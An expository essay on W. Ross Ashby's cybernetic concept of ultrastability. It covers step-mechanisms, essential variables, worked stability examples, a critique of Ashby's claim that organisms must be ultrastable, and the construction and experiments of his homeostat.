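# Ashby's ultrastability: designing systems that withstand disturbances their designers did not foresee

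## The problem Ashby set: adaptation as a kind of stability

Ultrastability is a concept from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) developed it to explain how a nervous system that obeys fixed physical laws can learn to behave suitably. An ultrastable system has certain vital quantities that must stay within limits. When one of them leaves its limits, the system keeps changing its own internal settings until it reaches one that keeps the vital quantities in range. Such a system can recover from some changes that its designer did not foresee.

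### Ashby's work from 1928 to 1960

Ashby read zoology at Cambridge, qualified in medicine and spent most of his career in mental hospitals, first as a psychiatrist and then in research. His theory of the brain began as a hobby. His daughter Jill writes in ashby.info's *Biography* that he started a journal on the subject in May 1928, while still a medical student, and kept it separately from his daily work for the rest of his life. The first title to join adaptation with equilibrium in Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) of his writings dates from 1940. That November Ashby had an illness that matched no textbook diagnosis, and around that time he wrote the two journal pages that he later said held "the essential discovery". A 196-page booklet, *The Origin of Adaptation* (1941), followed a year later.

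Ashby published several papers between 1945 and 1947. His 1947 paper on self-organizing systems dealt with what happens when one variable of a system can take only a few values. The homeostat, a four-unit machine he had built to demonstrate the theory, began working on 16 March 1948. He finished *Design for a Brain* in December 1950 and published it in 1952, with a second edition in 1960.

### The kitten and the fire

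Ashby chose a kitten meeting a fire as the one familiar case to which he could refer every general statement. The kitten's first reaction is unpredictable. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it as if it were a mouse. By the time the cat is grown, something in the animal has changed for the better. It sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low and jumps away when a hot coal falls out.

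Ashby asked what sort of change this is and why it should tend to improve behaviour. He could not say that the kitten moved back from the fire because doing so would later do it good, since the appearance of purpose was what he had to explain. He assumed that animal and surroundings are determinate, so that the same state always leads to the same behaviour. He also ruled out the genes as the source of the details. By his figures, a human being has about 50,000 genes and ten billion nerve cells, so there are far too few genes to specify every connection. A trainer can also teach the same dog to salivate at a bell and later teach it not to.

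Another difficulty is that a part's activity can be judged correct only by how it relates to everything else. An engine-driver sees a red light and bends his elbow, which closes the throttle. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. No nerve cell in the chain has malfunctioned, and no single cell represents the train or the signal. A builder therefore cannot get a good brain by giving each part a "correct" property of its own.

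### Variables, parameters and fields

Ashby's answer uses a few terms, most of which can be illustrated with a swinging pendulum. The variables are the quantities whose changes an observer follows, here the angle of the string from the vertical and the speed at which that angle is changing. Their values at one instant make up the state. The length of the string is a parameter because it stays fixed during the swing but affects how the pendulum moves. The thickness of the air and the strength of gravity are also parameters.

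The pendulum follows a path from each starting state through later states, and the field is the set of all these paths. In modern notation, the rule of motion is dx/dt = f(x, p), where x is the variables and p is the parameters. Each value of p gives one field.

Ashby gave figures for two lengths of string, with the weight leaving the vertical at 147 degrees per second in both cases. On a 40 cm string it later passes through the state "14 degrees, 129 degrees per second". On a 60 cm string it passes through "21 degrees, 121 degrees per second". The shorter pendulum never reaches that second state from the same start, because by the ordinary formula for a frictionless pendulum it is moving at only about 104 degrees per second when it gets to 21 degrees. Changing the string therefore replaces the field, whereas pushing the weight moves the pendulum to another state in the same field.

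A field of this kind exists only if the chosen variables determine what happens next. A pendulum's angle alone is not enough, because at 14 degrees the pendulum may be swinging out or back. In 1952 Ashby called a system that meets this condition "absolute", and a state from which it does not move a "resting state". By 1960 he called these "state-determined" systems and "states of equilibrium". He had also changed "step-function" to "step-mechanism", his term for a part that holds one value for a time and then jumps to another, which he needed for the next step of the theory.

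### Stability and runaway

A pendulum hanging in air comes back to rest after a push. If it has a stiff rod instead of a string and is balanced upright, the slightest lean makes gravity tip it further. The same object is stable when hanging and unstable when upright, so Ashby treated stability as a property of the field rather than of the object. He first marked out a region of states. A path is stable if it never leaves the region, and the field is stable within the region if every path there is stable.

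Stability in this sense does not require a return to one exact point. Many thermostats never settle completely but keep swinging slightly around the set temperature. A thermostat set at 37 °C and disturbed to 40 °C is stable if the temperature is then certain to stay between 36 and 40 °C.

Now suppose someone assembles the thermostat with one connection reversed. Warmth turns the heating up, the extra heating produces more warmth, and the deviation grows with each trip round the circuit. Nothing in the thermostat's own action limits this runaway. Ashby remarked that to find a limit we would have to bring in some new topic, such as the melting point of the solder.

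Both thermostats contain feedback, because temperature affects the heating and the heating affects temperature. Feedback can therefore produce either result, depending on how the parts are connected. Ashby pointed out that joining two stable systems may produce an unstable whole, and that joining two unstable ones may produce a stable whole.

A state-determined system is not necessarily stable, so stability has to be established case by case. In the summary of the second edition, Ashby wrote that all isolated state-determined systems move towards equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic mechanical systems wander over nearly all the states open to them and never settle.

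### Essential variables and homeostasis

Most of an animal's variables can change a good deal without harm. A man whose hair is cut from four inches to one is no worse off, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within limits for the animal to survive. They are closely linked, so a large change in one sooner or later brings large changes in the rest. When a rat's pulse stops, for example, its breathing soon stops and its body temperature falls.

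Ashby proposed to identify the essential variables by experiment, starting members of a species from many different states and observing what follows. After a large change in some variables, the animal returns to normal. After a large change in the essential ones, the deviations grow until the animal is very different from what it was. The line between the two classes is blurred, and Ashby was content with a rough order of importance. For a machine, somebody has to choose which variables count as essential.

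In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Claude Bernard argued that animals can live freely in a changing world because the fluids around their cells stay nearly constant. Walter Cannon later used the word homeostasis for the processes that keep these fluids stable, and Ashby built directly on Cannon's account. One of Ashby's examples is blood sugar. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm begins. When the level falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and appetite increases. When the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess.

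These mechanisms are inborn, so they do not explain learning, but they gave Ashby a clear picture of how an adapted system behaves. When a disturbance starts to push an essential variable out of its range, that initial change triggers a process that opposes it.

### Animal and environment as one system

Even these bodily mechanisms work partly through the outside world. Sweating cools the skin only if the surrounding air can take up more water. Faster breathing removes carbon dioxide from the blood only if the air contains less than 5 per cent of it. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to travel, search and find a way down to the river. Ashby saw these cases as a continuous series, with the cat by the fire at the far end. The cat keeps its skin temperature within limits by moving nearer or further away, much as sweating and shivering do for its blood temperature.

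Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits, and he equated this with stability. If the essential variables are e₁, …, eₖ and each eᵢ has limits aᵢ and bᵢ, then the states in which aᵢ ≤ eᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i form a region. Animal and environment are adapted to each other if the paths that start in that region stay in it.

The stability belongs to the cat and the fire together. The fire acts on the cat, and the cat, by moving, changes the fire's effect on it. Ashby therefore treated the two as a single system with feedback, and from that point in the book "the system" means the organism and its environment together. Nobody can tell whether the cat's habits are adapted by studying the cat alone, because the same habits might be useless or fatal in other surroundings.

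Ashby drew the boundary between organism and environment by function, and he allowed it to move. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, we can count the arm as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. We have the same choice with a sculptor's chisel, and even with the bones of the sculptor's arm. When a child learns to chew bread without biting its tongue, both bread and tongue are environment to the cerebral cortex, the part of the brain that Ashby held chiefly responsible for learning. In practice, this means that an injury to a limb presents the cortex with the same kind of problem as a change in the outside world, since both change the effect of a given command.

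An obvious objection to measuring adaptation by survival is that it would make the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes better adapted than Archimedes. Ashby raised the case himself and did not really resolve it. He replied that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures, and he left out behaviour that serves the species at the individual's expense or has to do with breeding. Within those limits the definition seems workable to me, and an observer can test it without guessing what the animal wants.

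### Two kinds of disturbance

A disturbance can affect a system in two ways. The first is to push a variable, as when someone knocks a pendulum or opens a window in a heated room. This changes the system's state but not its field, so if the field is stable, the system returns along paths already in it. An ordinary thermostat can handle any number of such pushes if they are not too large.

A disturbance can also change a parameter, which replaces the old field with a new one. Sometimes this does little harm. A pendulum on a longer string, for example, still comes to rest at the bottom. In the worse cases Ashby listed, the resting state moves, splits into several or turns into an endless cycle, or a stable system becomes unstable. Reversing a thermostat's connection while it is running causes this last kind of change. Its corrections then drive the temperature away from the target, and stronger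 corrections make the error larger.

Blood sugar illustrates both kinds of disturbance. When a healthy person drinks 100 g of glucose in water, the drink pushes the blood sugar level up, and the level then falls again. In a diabetic who starts at the same level, the same drink pushes it much higher. Ashby treated the degree of diabetes as a parameter, with a different field for each value. The engine-driver who crosses the cab is also an example of a changed parameter, because the link between elbow and throttle has changed sign.

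The effect of a parameter change also depends on how long it lasts. A tap on a tendon alters a parameter for a moment. The original field then returns, leaving only a displaced state, which a stable system corrects like any other displacement. An observer therefore cannot tell from a single abnormal reading which kind of disturbance has occurred. Later readings are better evidence, because a lasting parameter change makes the variables follow different paths from the same states.

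In these terms, Ashby could describe the kitten as a determinate machine that begins with chaotic behaviour and ends with its parts so coordinated that the whole keeps certain variables within limits. He asked what sort of thermostat, put together at random, could rearrange its own parts until it held its temperature steady. The designer of a gas thermostat has to get six relations right in combination, from how the capsule swells to how the flame affects the capsule, and a wrong choice for the sixth can ruin the result even after the other five are settled. A device this simple has an even chance of being stable if it is assembled at random, but the odds usually worsen as variables are added.

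Ashby showed that the stability of a state-determined system can change only if some parameter changes its value. So if the kitten by the fire goes from unstable to stable while the fire and the room stay the same, some quantities inside the kitten must act as parameters to its behaviour and change value as it learns.

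## Ultrastability defined

Whatever changes inside the kitten must stay constant long enough for the animal to behave in one consistent way, then take a new value so that it behaves in another. Ashby found parts with this property, called step-mechanisms, in many places. An electric fuse keeps a low resistance for years and then suddenly has a very high one. A strand of elastic pulls in proportion to its length until it snaps, then stops pulling.

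### Step-mechanisms and critical states

A fuse takes a moment to melt, so strictly speaking its resistance changes continuously. Ashby accepted this and counted a change as a step if it was very quick compared with the other events under study. Whether a change is a step therefore depends on the time-scale. For example, the function x = tanh t rises smoothly from about −1 to about +1. Plotted from t = −2 to 2, it is a gentle curve, but plotted from t = −40 to 40, it looks like a vertical jump between two flat lines.

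A critical state is a state at which a step-mechanism jumps. The fuse's critical state is the current that blows it, and the elastic's is the length at which it breaks. A step-mechanism can have a different critical state for each of its values. After an injury to the spinal cord, for example, the bladder may start to empty automatically. The nerve centre responsible becomes active when the volume of urine rises above an upper level, and inactive when the volume falls below a lower one.

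Neither the fuse nor the elastic jumps under ordinary loads. Ashby thought this was typical. Machines break when run too fast, insulation fails at high voltage, and parts melt when they get too hot. He saw a widespread tendency for sudden changes to occur when variables go far from their usual values, though he knew of no strict law to that effect.

### From one field to the next

While a step-mechanism holds its value, it acts as a parameter to the remaining variables, which Ashby called the main variables. Its value therefore fixes their field. A step-mechanism with two values gives two fields, and n of them give up to 2ⁿ. Ashby calculated that 35 two-valued step-mechanisms would give a man ten new fields a second, day and night, for seventy years.

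The field in turn affects the step-mechanism, because it determines whether the variables will reach a critical state. All, none, or about half of the paths in a field may lead to one. If the present path does, the step-mechanism jumps and the main variables have a new field. If the path in the new field also leads to a critical state, the step-mechanism jumps again. The process ends when a jump produces a field in which the path does not reach a critical state, called the terminal field.

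Ashby's principle of ultrastability is that an ultrastable system "acts selectively towards the fields of the main variables", discarding those that lead to a critical state and keeping those that do not. His definition also requires the whole system to be state-determined and to have enough step-mechanisms that we can ignore the possibility of running out of new values.

As with the pendulum, let x stand for the main variables and p for the values of the step-mechanisms. Let R be a region of states with critical states all around its edge, and let P be the repertoire, the set of values that p can take.

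- While x is inside R, p is constant and x follows dx/dt = f(x, p).
- When x reaches the edge of R, p jumps to another value in P, and x continues from where it is under the new rule.
- A value of p is terminal if the path that starts from the current x never reaches the edge again.

Ashby assumed in his mathematical appendix that each new value of p is a random sample from a given distribution. A machine can use such values and still be determinate if its builder draws them beforehand and wires them in.

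Ashby illustrated the process with two main variables and four fields. In field I, the path runs from the starting point to the edge of the region. A step-mechanism then jumps and changes the field to II, but the path from there still leads outwards, to another critical state. Field III has a stable resting state inside the region, but the path from the point the system has reached leads outwards, so this field is discarded too. In field IV, the path from the same point runs inwards to a resting state, and the changes stop. Because the process tries only one path in each field, it can evidently discard a field that would have worked from most other starting points.

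An observer who saw only the main variables would see the machine change its behaviour for no reason they could detect, but one who also saw the step-mechanisms would find a single permanent field and no spontaneous change. Ashby had used this in his 1947 paper on self-organizing systems to argue that a strictly determinate machine can change its own organization. Shalizi words this more carefully in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, saying that the organization can "apparently" change.

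### Two feedback loops

By 1960 Ashby was describing the same mechanism as two feedback loops, in a passage quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*. The primary loop runs between the environment and a "reacting part" of the organism, through the senses and muscles. The second loop, which is much slower and works only intermittently, runs from the environment to certain continuous variables, and from them to the step-mechanisms. The step-mechanisms change value only when those variables pass outside given limits. They are parameters to the reacting part, so they determine how it responds to the environment. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) identifies the continuous variables in the second loop as the essential variables.

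An experiment by O. H. Mowrer, which Ashby analysed in 1952, has both loops. Mowrer put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the current. The rat jumped, ran, squealed, bit the floor and eventually pressed the pedal. After the tenth trial it usually went straight to the pedal. The fast loop goes from the floor to the rat's skin, through its brain to its muscles, and through the pedal back to the floor. On Ashby's account, strong excitation from the shocks also makes step-mechanisms in the brain jump, which changes the connection between feeling a shock and moving. The jumps continue until a shock produces a movement that ends the shock.

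Recent papers still define ultrastability by its two levels. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls it a two-level feedback architecture, and *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) describes a second-order loop that acts on the system's own regulatory mechanisms. The fungal paper also calls essential variables "intrinsic parameters" whose deviations trigger reorganization regardless of external conditions. This departs from Ashby's scheme, in which they are variables and external conditions largely move them, as the shocks did in Mowrer's box.

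Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal. Ashby had at least part of an answer in 1952, when he placed the critical states between the normal values and the extreme limits compatible with life. A variable can then go far enough to trigger a change and still leave the animal alive.

### A worked example: the reversed sign

The smallest useful example has one essential variable, x, with critical states at x = 1 and x = −1. Left to itself x runs away, at a rate per second of x′ = x. A controller acts on it with a push u, and the environment multiplies the push by a coefficient b:

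x′ = x + bu, with u = −2sx.

Here s is a step-mechanism with two values, 1 and −1. Substituting for u gives x′ = (1 − 2bs)x, so the behaviour depends only on the product of b and s.

| Environment b | Step-mechanism s | Motion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x′ = −x | returns to 0 |
| −1 | 1 | x′ = 3x | runs away |
| −1 | −1 | x′ = −x | returns to 0 |
| 1 | −1 | x′ = 3x | runs away |

Initially, b = 1 and s = 1. If something pushes x to 0.5, x decays toward 0 and s stays at 1. If somebody instead reverses b when x is 0.1, the controller's push adds to the runaway, and x grows as 0.1e³ᵗ. It reaches the critical value 1 after ln(10)/3 ≈ 0.77 seconds. Then s jumps to −1, which restores the motion x′ = −x, and three seconds after the reversal x has fallen to about 0.11. If s had been unable to change, x would by then have been about 810.

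The controller neither measures b nor records that it changed. The new value of s suits only the new environment, so restoring b to 1 will cause another runaway and another jump.

After the jump, the mechanism has to wait for x to move away from 1 before it checks again. At the moment of the jump x is still at 1, so an immediate check would flip s straight back. Ashby regarded this delay as essential to the method. It must be long enough for a good setting to take effect, but a bad setting may do serious damage if the delay is too long.

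Two values of s are enough only because the disturbance was a plain reversal. Suppose instead that b falls from 1 to 0.4. Then x′ = 0.2x when s is 1, and x′ = 1.8x when s is −1. Neither field is terminal, so s keeps flipping while x grows. Ashby's definition excludes this case by requiring a plentiful supply of step-mechanism values.

### Trial and error

Ashby thought that this process gives an exact meaning to "trial and error", which he defined by five conditions:

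1. The organism makes trials only when it is "dissatisfied" or "irritated" in some way.
2. Each trial lasts for a finite time.
3. As long as the irritation continues, so do the trials.
4. The next trial has no special relation to the one before. It is different, but it is not better.
5. The process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation.

In the worked example, reaching x = 1 or x = −1 counts as irritation and each value of s is a trial.

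Ashby's introductory example from biology was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When the zoologist H. S. Jennings sent a cloud of carmine particles at it, the animal at first carried on as usual. It then bent to one side, briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, and contracted into its tube. When it came out and met the particles again, it contracted at once, without repeating the earlier reactions. Finally it broke loose and swam away. Jennings had concluded that aimless changes can lead to adaptation if they continue until the injurious condition ends. Ashby agreed, but noted that Jennings had given no physical reason why the animal would keep the successful change and drop the others. Step-mechanisms with suitably placed critical states would provide one.

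*Stentor* fits the fourth condition rather poorly, though. Jennings reported that its reactions usually come in the same order, from bending slightly to abandoning its tube, so the later trials look like stronger versions of the earlier ones. An inborn sequence of responses would also produce that order. The undirected thrashing of Mowrer's rat is closer to what Ashby defined.

### How ultrastability differs from related ideas

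An ordinarily stable system can remain stable after some parameter changes without a second loop. In the worked example, if s stays at 1 and b falls from 1 to 0.8, the motion becomes x′ = −0.6x, so x still returns to zero, only more slowly. Evidence of ultrastability must therefore show that the main variables went through a succession of fields and stopped at a stable one, not just that the system recovered from a parameter change. Ashby granted that if we count the step-mechanisms among the variables, both kinds of system have a single permanent field and show no essential difference. He justified the "ultra" by comparing the main variables alone. An ordinary autopilot connected the wrong way round makes every roll worse, while an ultrastable one would change its connections until the plane flew level.

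A system can achieve homeostasis with a fixed mechanism such as a thermostat. *The ECCO System* contrasts a simple error-control device, which has a fixed structure, with Ashby's homeostat, which has a variable internal structure and a fixed "meta-structure" that governs how the internal one changes. Some later writers blur homeostasis and ultrastability. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) applies "ultrastability" to a system's normal operation inside its "viability zone", then adds that the system may find new parameters if a variable crosses the limits. Only the addition goes beyond homeostasis. An ultrastable system also needs no set point. In the example, a field that brought x to rest at 0.6 would have been as acceptable as one that brought it to zero.

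A system with several stable states may look ultrastable because it too can jump and then stay put. A ball on a surface with two hollows will rest in either of them, and a hard enough push moves it from one to the other. But the ball stays in whichever hollow it reaches, whether or not that is good for anything. In an ultrastable system the jumps continue as long as the essential variables keep reaching critical states. (Ashby's own term "multistable" is no help here. As Di Paolo explains, it refers to a system made up of ultrastable subsystems.)

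Learning by error correction changes a setting a little at a time, in a direction that should reduce the error. An ultrastable system changes its setting only when its essential variables go out of range, and the new setting may be worse. Krippendorff's definition in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastability* accordingly specifies change "in steps or jumps, not along a continuum". Jumping works without information about which direction to move. In the example, a rule for adjusting s gradually would need the sign of b to determine whether to raise or lower s, and that sign has changed. However, failed trials bring no partial improvement. Ashby saw that the homeostat differed in this respect from living things such as a puppy, which becomes steadier on its legs day by day.

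Ultrastability most closely resembles natural selection. Ashby himself argued that stable fields tend to replace unstable ones because an unstable field tends to destroy itself, just as successful forms tend to replace unsuccessful ones because the dead cannot breed. The editors' introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* likewise compares the random resetting of connections to mutation. However, natural selection works on a population whose members die and leave copies of themselves, while an ultrastable system is one individual that tries one setting at a time, makes no copies and has to survive its failures. Ashby thought evolution could produce such individuals in small stages, because even a single step-mechanism that changed value when the animal was in distress might improve its chance of survival.

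### Terminal fields that are not stable

The principle does not guarantee that the search ends in a stable field. A field is terminal if the present path never reaches a critical state, and an unstable field can meet that condition. Ashby admitted that "a little ingenuity" can produce such fields. In the worked example, if x is exactly 0 when s has the wrong value, x′ = 3x keeps x at 0, so the step-mechanism never jumps and the system stays in an unstable field.

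Ashby replied in part that such fields are less likely to end the search. He argued that a field's chance of being terminal is proportional to the fraction of points on the region's edge from which the path stays inside. If this fraction is 1 for half of all the fields that arise and 0.1 for the other half, the second group makes up about 9 per cent of terminal fields.

The rest of the reply is that any real system meets small, occasional, random disturbances. In the unstable field above, a nudge of 0.001 grows to the critical value in about 2.3 seconds. The step-mechanism then jumps, and the system gets a field it can stay in. Ashby illustrated the general point with three fields. One has its resting state near the edge of the region, one has an endless cycle that passes near the edge, and one has a compact resting state near the centre. A disturbance that takes the system past the critical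 states in the first two may not do so in the third, so the third kind tends to last longer.

By the appendix's calculation, if a field has probability k of surviving one disturbance, its long-run share of the total is proportional to how often it arises divided by 1 − k. Suppose two kinds of terminal field arise equally often, one with k = 0.99 and the other with k = 0.5. They last 100 and 2 disturbances on average, so at any late moment the system has about a 98 per cent chance of being in the sturdier kind.

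This is only a tendency, and it depends on disturbances being small. A large disturbance can drive a system out of a good field, because the step-mechanism responds to the critical state regardless of what brought the system there. When there is little disturbance, a bad terminal field may also last a long time, and the first sign of trouble will then be a runaway.

### Must organisms be ultrastable?

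The argument so far shows that an ultrastable system would adapt much as animals do. In 1952 Ashby made the much stronger claim that "the organism must be ultrastable". He illustrated his reasoning with a pharmacologist who tests a drug on a frog's heart. The drug slows the pulse throughout one day, then quickens it throughout the next morning.

1. The organism and its environment form a state-determined system.
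2. The organism behaves regularly in one way for a time, and then regularly in another way.
3. Some quantity that affects the behaviour must therefore have changed.
4. That quantity must have stayed constant during each period, because otherwise the behaviour would not have been regular.
5. Its values in the two periods must have been different, because otherwise the behaviour would not have changed. It therefore behaved as a step-mechanism.
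6. Organisms have many such step-mechanisms, and not just a few.
7. Organisms adapt by trial and error, as defined above. The step-mechanisms therefore change only when the organism is in difficulty, which places their critical states between the normal values of the essential variables and the limits of survival.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because a slow continuous change can give much the same record as a sudden one. Suppose that in the worked example b stays at 1 while s drifts from 1 down to 0.6 during a day of tests. After every push x still returns to zero, but the time it takes to get halfway back rises from 0.7 to 3.5 seconds. An observer who noted only whether x returned would call the behaviour regular all day. If s drifts past 0.5 overnight, x runs away the next morning, although nothing has jumped. Ashby could fairly answer that more careful measurements would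 have shown the returns getting slower, but then the conclusion depends on how good the measurements are. The formal theorem in his appendix does not resolve this, because it assumes that the fields "interchange instantaneously".

Adaptation does not seem to need jumps. Suppose that b has reversed, x has reached 1, and s falls by 10 units a second while x is above 1. Then x peaks at about 1.25 and returns to 1 after 0.3 seconds, when s stops at −2 and the motion is x′ = −3x. This system changes its parameter only while x is above 1, yet the change is continuous. Di Paolo treats step-mechanisms as one possible way for essential variables to act on parameters, and his own simulated robots used changes in neural connections instead. *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks* (2014) treats Di Paolo's triggered plasticity and Ashby's random resetting as two examples of one mechanism.

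Ashby raised the objection that several variables might together produce the effect although none of them is a step-mechanism. He replied that a group that behaves towards the system as a step-function is one, because the term "is defined primarily as a form of behaviour, not as a thing". His plausible example was a ring of nerve cells that excite one another. If each trip round the ring weakens the excitation, it dies out, and if each trip strengthens it, it rises to a maximum. The ring as a whole therefore has two lasting levels of activity. Gradual change can be treated the same way, since a change that takes 0.3 seconds looks like a step to anyone who watches for an hour.

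The reply saves the argument but makes it much less informative. If anything that switches behaviour between two regular patterns counts as a step-mechanism on a long enough time-scale, the conclusion follows almost from the definition. It no longer helps a physiologist decide what sort of part to look for, and no discovery about the parts could refute it. Ashby conceded that direct evidence of step-mechanisms in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking", though he added that nobody had searched systematically. His candidates ranged from cell membranes to nerve fibres that make and break contact. The broad definition also covers systems that jump at random, systems that slide and systems that correct their errors bit by bit, although these differ greatly in how quickly they find a good setting and in what information they need beforehand.

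A smaller problem is that Ashby's argument does not rule out chance. He argued that an indeterminate event might explain the frog heart's overnight change but not its regularity before and after. A lasting switch that chance occasionally flips would explain both. It would still have the form of a step-mechanism, but it would not need a critical state to trigger it.

Even on the broad definition, an organism can have step-mechanisms without being ultrastable. One of Ashby's examples is the level of sex hormones in the blood, which jumps at puberty without being triggered by a threat to the animal's survival. Only the seventh premise, that organisms adapt by trial and error in his sense, links the jumps to danger. An animal that learns by gradual correction or by copying others does not satisfy that premise, so the proof does not apply to it.

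## The homeostat and what it did

It is possible to build an ultrastable machine, whether or not organisms must be ultrastable. Ashby built the homeostat to give his reasoning "an objective and independent test". He connected one or more of its units, let them settle, and then pushed a magnet, reversed a connection or acted as an animal trainer while a tracing recorded what followed.

### Construction

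The homeostat has four identical units, each a box with a magnet on top that swings on a pivot. The essential variables are the four angles by which the magnets deviate from their central positions. Ashby built the homeostat from war-surplus parts, mainly old radar units, according to Asaro's *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (2006). The British Library's Untold Lives blog (2016) credits a laboratory assistant with helping him.

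Each magnet carries a wire whose tip dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough keep up a voltage gradient along the water, so the voltage on the wire depends on where the magnet points. The wire leads to a valve (a vacuum tube), where this voltage controls how much current passes. Another part of the circuit supplies a constant current. When the magnet is central, the valve takes exactly that current and nothing flows out of the unit. When the magnet turns, the valve takes more or less, and the difference becomes the unit's output. This output current is roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation, and its direction depends on which way the magnet has turned.

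Four coils act on each unit's magnet. Three carry the output currents of the other three units, and the fourth carries the unit's own output back to it. The turning force on the magnet is roughly proportional to the sum of these currents, counting their signs. Each current first passes through a commutator, which sets its polarity, and a potentiometer, which sets the fraction that reaches the coil. The sixteen coils therefore give the machine 32 parameters, all of which the operator can set by hand from the front panels.

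With fixed settings, the machine is an ordinary feedback system, stable for some settings and not for others. Ashby made it ultrastable by adding a stepping switch, which he called a uniselector, to each unit. The operator can send any of the unit's inputs through this switch instead of through the hand controls. The switch has 25 positions, and each gives the input a different polarity and strength. Ashby took the values from Fisher and Yates's table of random numbers. The machine's four switches give it a repertoire of 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

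A unit's stepping switch moves only when its magnet reaches a critical state, about 45 degrees to either side of the centre. At that deviation, the unit's output becomes strong enough to close a relay, which powers the switch. A separate device regularly interrupts the power, so the switch moves one position every two to three seconds while the magnet stays out of range.

In practice the machine may try far fewer combinations than 390,625. A stepping switch goes through its positions in a fixed order. If all four magnets passed 45 degrees at the same time and stayed there, the switches would advance together, and the machine would return to its first combination after 25 trials, or about a minute. It can reach the other combinations only if the magnets pass 45 degrees at different times.

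According to Ashby's account of the relay, a unit can stop searching before its needle rests in the middle of the trough. If a magnet kept swinging from 30 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other, the relay would never close and the machine would keep its setting. Asaro instead describes each unit as searching until its needle rests in the middle.

### The equation of motion

Let xᵢ be the deviation of magnet i from its centre, and let a dot stand for a rate of change, so that ẋᵢ is the speed at which the magnet is turning. Ashby assumed that all four units were built alike and that every effect was proportional to its cause. His equation for each magnet is then:

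d/dt(mẋᵢ) = −kẋᵢ + l(p − q)(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄)

- m depends on the magnet's moment of inertia, so the left side is the rate at which its momentum changes.
- k is the friction on the vane that moves through the water.
- p and q are the voltages at the two ends of the trough, and l depends on the valve. Together they determine how strongly a given deviation acts on the magnets.
- aᵢⱼ is the effect of unit j on unit i. The commutator sets its sign and the potentiometer sets its size, unless the stepping switch has taken over from them. When i and j are the same, it is the unit's effect on itself.

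As it stands, this is a system of eight variables, four angles and four speeds. If friction is large compared with inertia, each magnet almost immediately reaches the speed at which friction balances the coils. Ashby therefore let m shrink to zero. With time measured in units of k/l(p − q), and written τ, the equation becomes:

dxᵢ/dτ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄

The four angles are now enough to determine what happens next, and the field depends only on the sixteen values of a.

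### One unit and two units

In the simplest recorded test, a single unit fed its output back into itself through its stepping switch. Its equation is dx/dτ = ax, where x is the magnet's displacement from the centre and a is set by the switch. After a push, the magnet returns to the centre if a is negative and moves further from it if a is positive, so the switch keeps stepping until it reaches a negative value.

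The trace starts with a stable setting. The operator pushed the magnet aside and it came straight back. He then reversed the polarity of the connection, and the magnet ran away past its critical state. The switch moved on one position, which happened to give a stable field, and the magnet returned. Another push confirmed its stability. When the operator reversed the polarity again, that setting became unstable. This time the switch went through three positions that gave unstable fields before the fourth brought the magnet back.

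One trial and then four is about what chance would give. If half the switch's values have the right sign, a search takes two trials on average and needs four or more about one time in eight.

In the next test, two units acted on each other. The operator controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, while the stepping switch in unit 1 controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, pushing magnet 2 up made magnet 1 move up too. The operator then reversed the effect of 1 on 2, and both magnets ran away. The switch reached a stable field on its first trial. Pushing magnet 2 up now made magnet 1 move down, so the switch had reversed the effect of 2 on 1, cancelling the operator's reversal. When he reversed his connection again, the switch needed three trials to compensate. Ashby compared this with a rat that has learned to find food at the right fork of a maze and then has to find it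 at the left.

A small calculation shows how easy this problem is. Suppose that each unit also has an effect of −1 on itself, that unit 2 affects unit 1 with strength b, and that unit 1 affects unit 2 with strength c. The equations are:

dx₁/dτ = −x₁ + bx₂

dx₂/dτ = cx₁ − x₂

The pair is stable if the product bc is less than 1. With b = 1 and c = −2, the product is −2, so the pair is stable. If the operator reverses c to 2, the product becomes 2 and the magnets run away. Changing b to −1 restores stability by reversing the other connection, as in Ashby's trace. But b = 0.4 would also work, since it makes the product 0.8. Any value of b below 0.5 works, including every negative value and weak positive ones. The machine can therefore recover without exactly correcting for the operator's change, sometimes just by weakening a connection.

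### Three units in a ring

Ashby then connected three units in a ring, with unit 1 acting on 2, 2 on 3, and 3 on 1. He fixed the connection from 3 to 1 so that magnet 1 always moved in the opposite direction to magnet 3. A stepping switch controlled the effect of 1 on 2, and the operator controlled the effect of 2 on 3.

Initially, a downward push on magnet 1 moved magnet 2 down, and then magnet 3. Magnet 3 then drove magnet 1 back up, so the ring opposed the push. When the operator reversed magnet 2's effect on magnet 3, the ring added to any push and the system became unstable. The switch kept changing until stability returned. When the operator pushed magnet 1 down again, magnet 2 went up, magnet 3 went down, and magnet 1 came back as before.

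| Stage | 1 acts on 2 | 2 acts on 3 | 3 acts on 1 | Effect of the whole ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reversal | same direction | same direction | opposite | opposes a push |
| After the operator's reversal | same direction | opposite | opposite | adds to a push |
| After the switch has changed | opposite | opposite | opposite | opposes a push |

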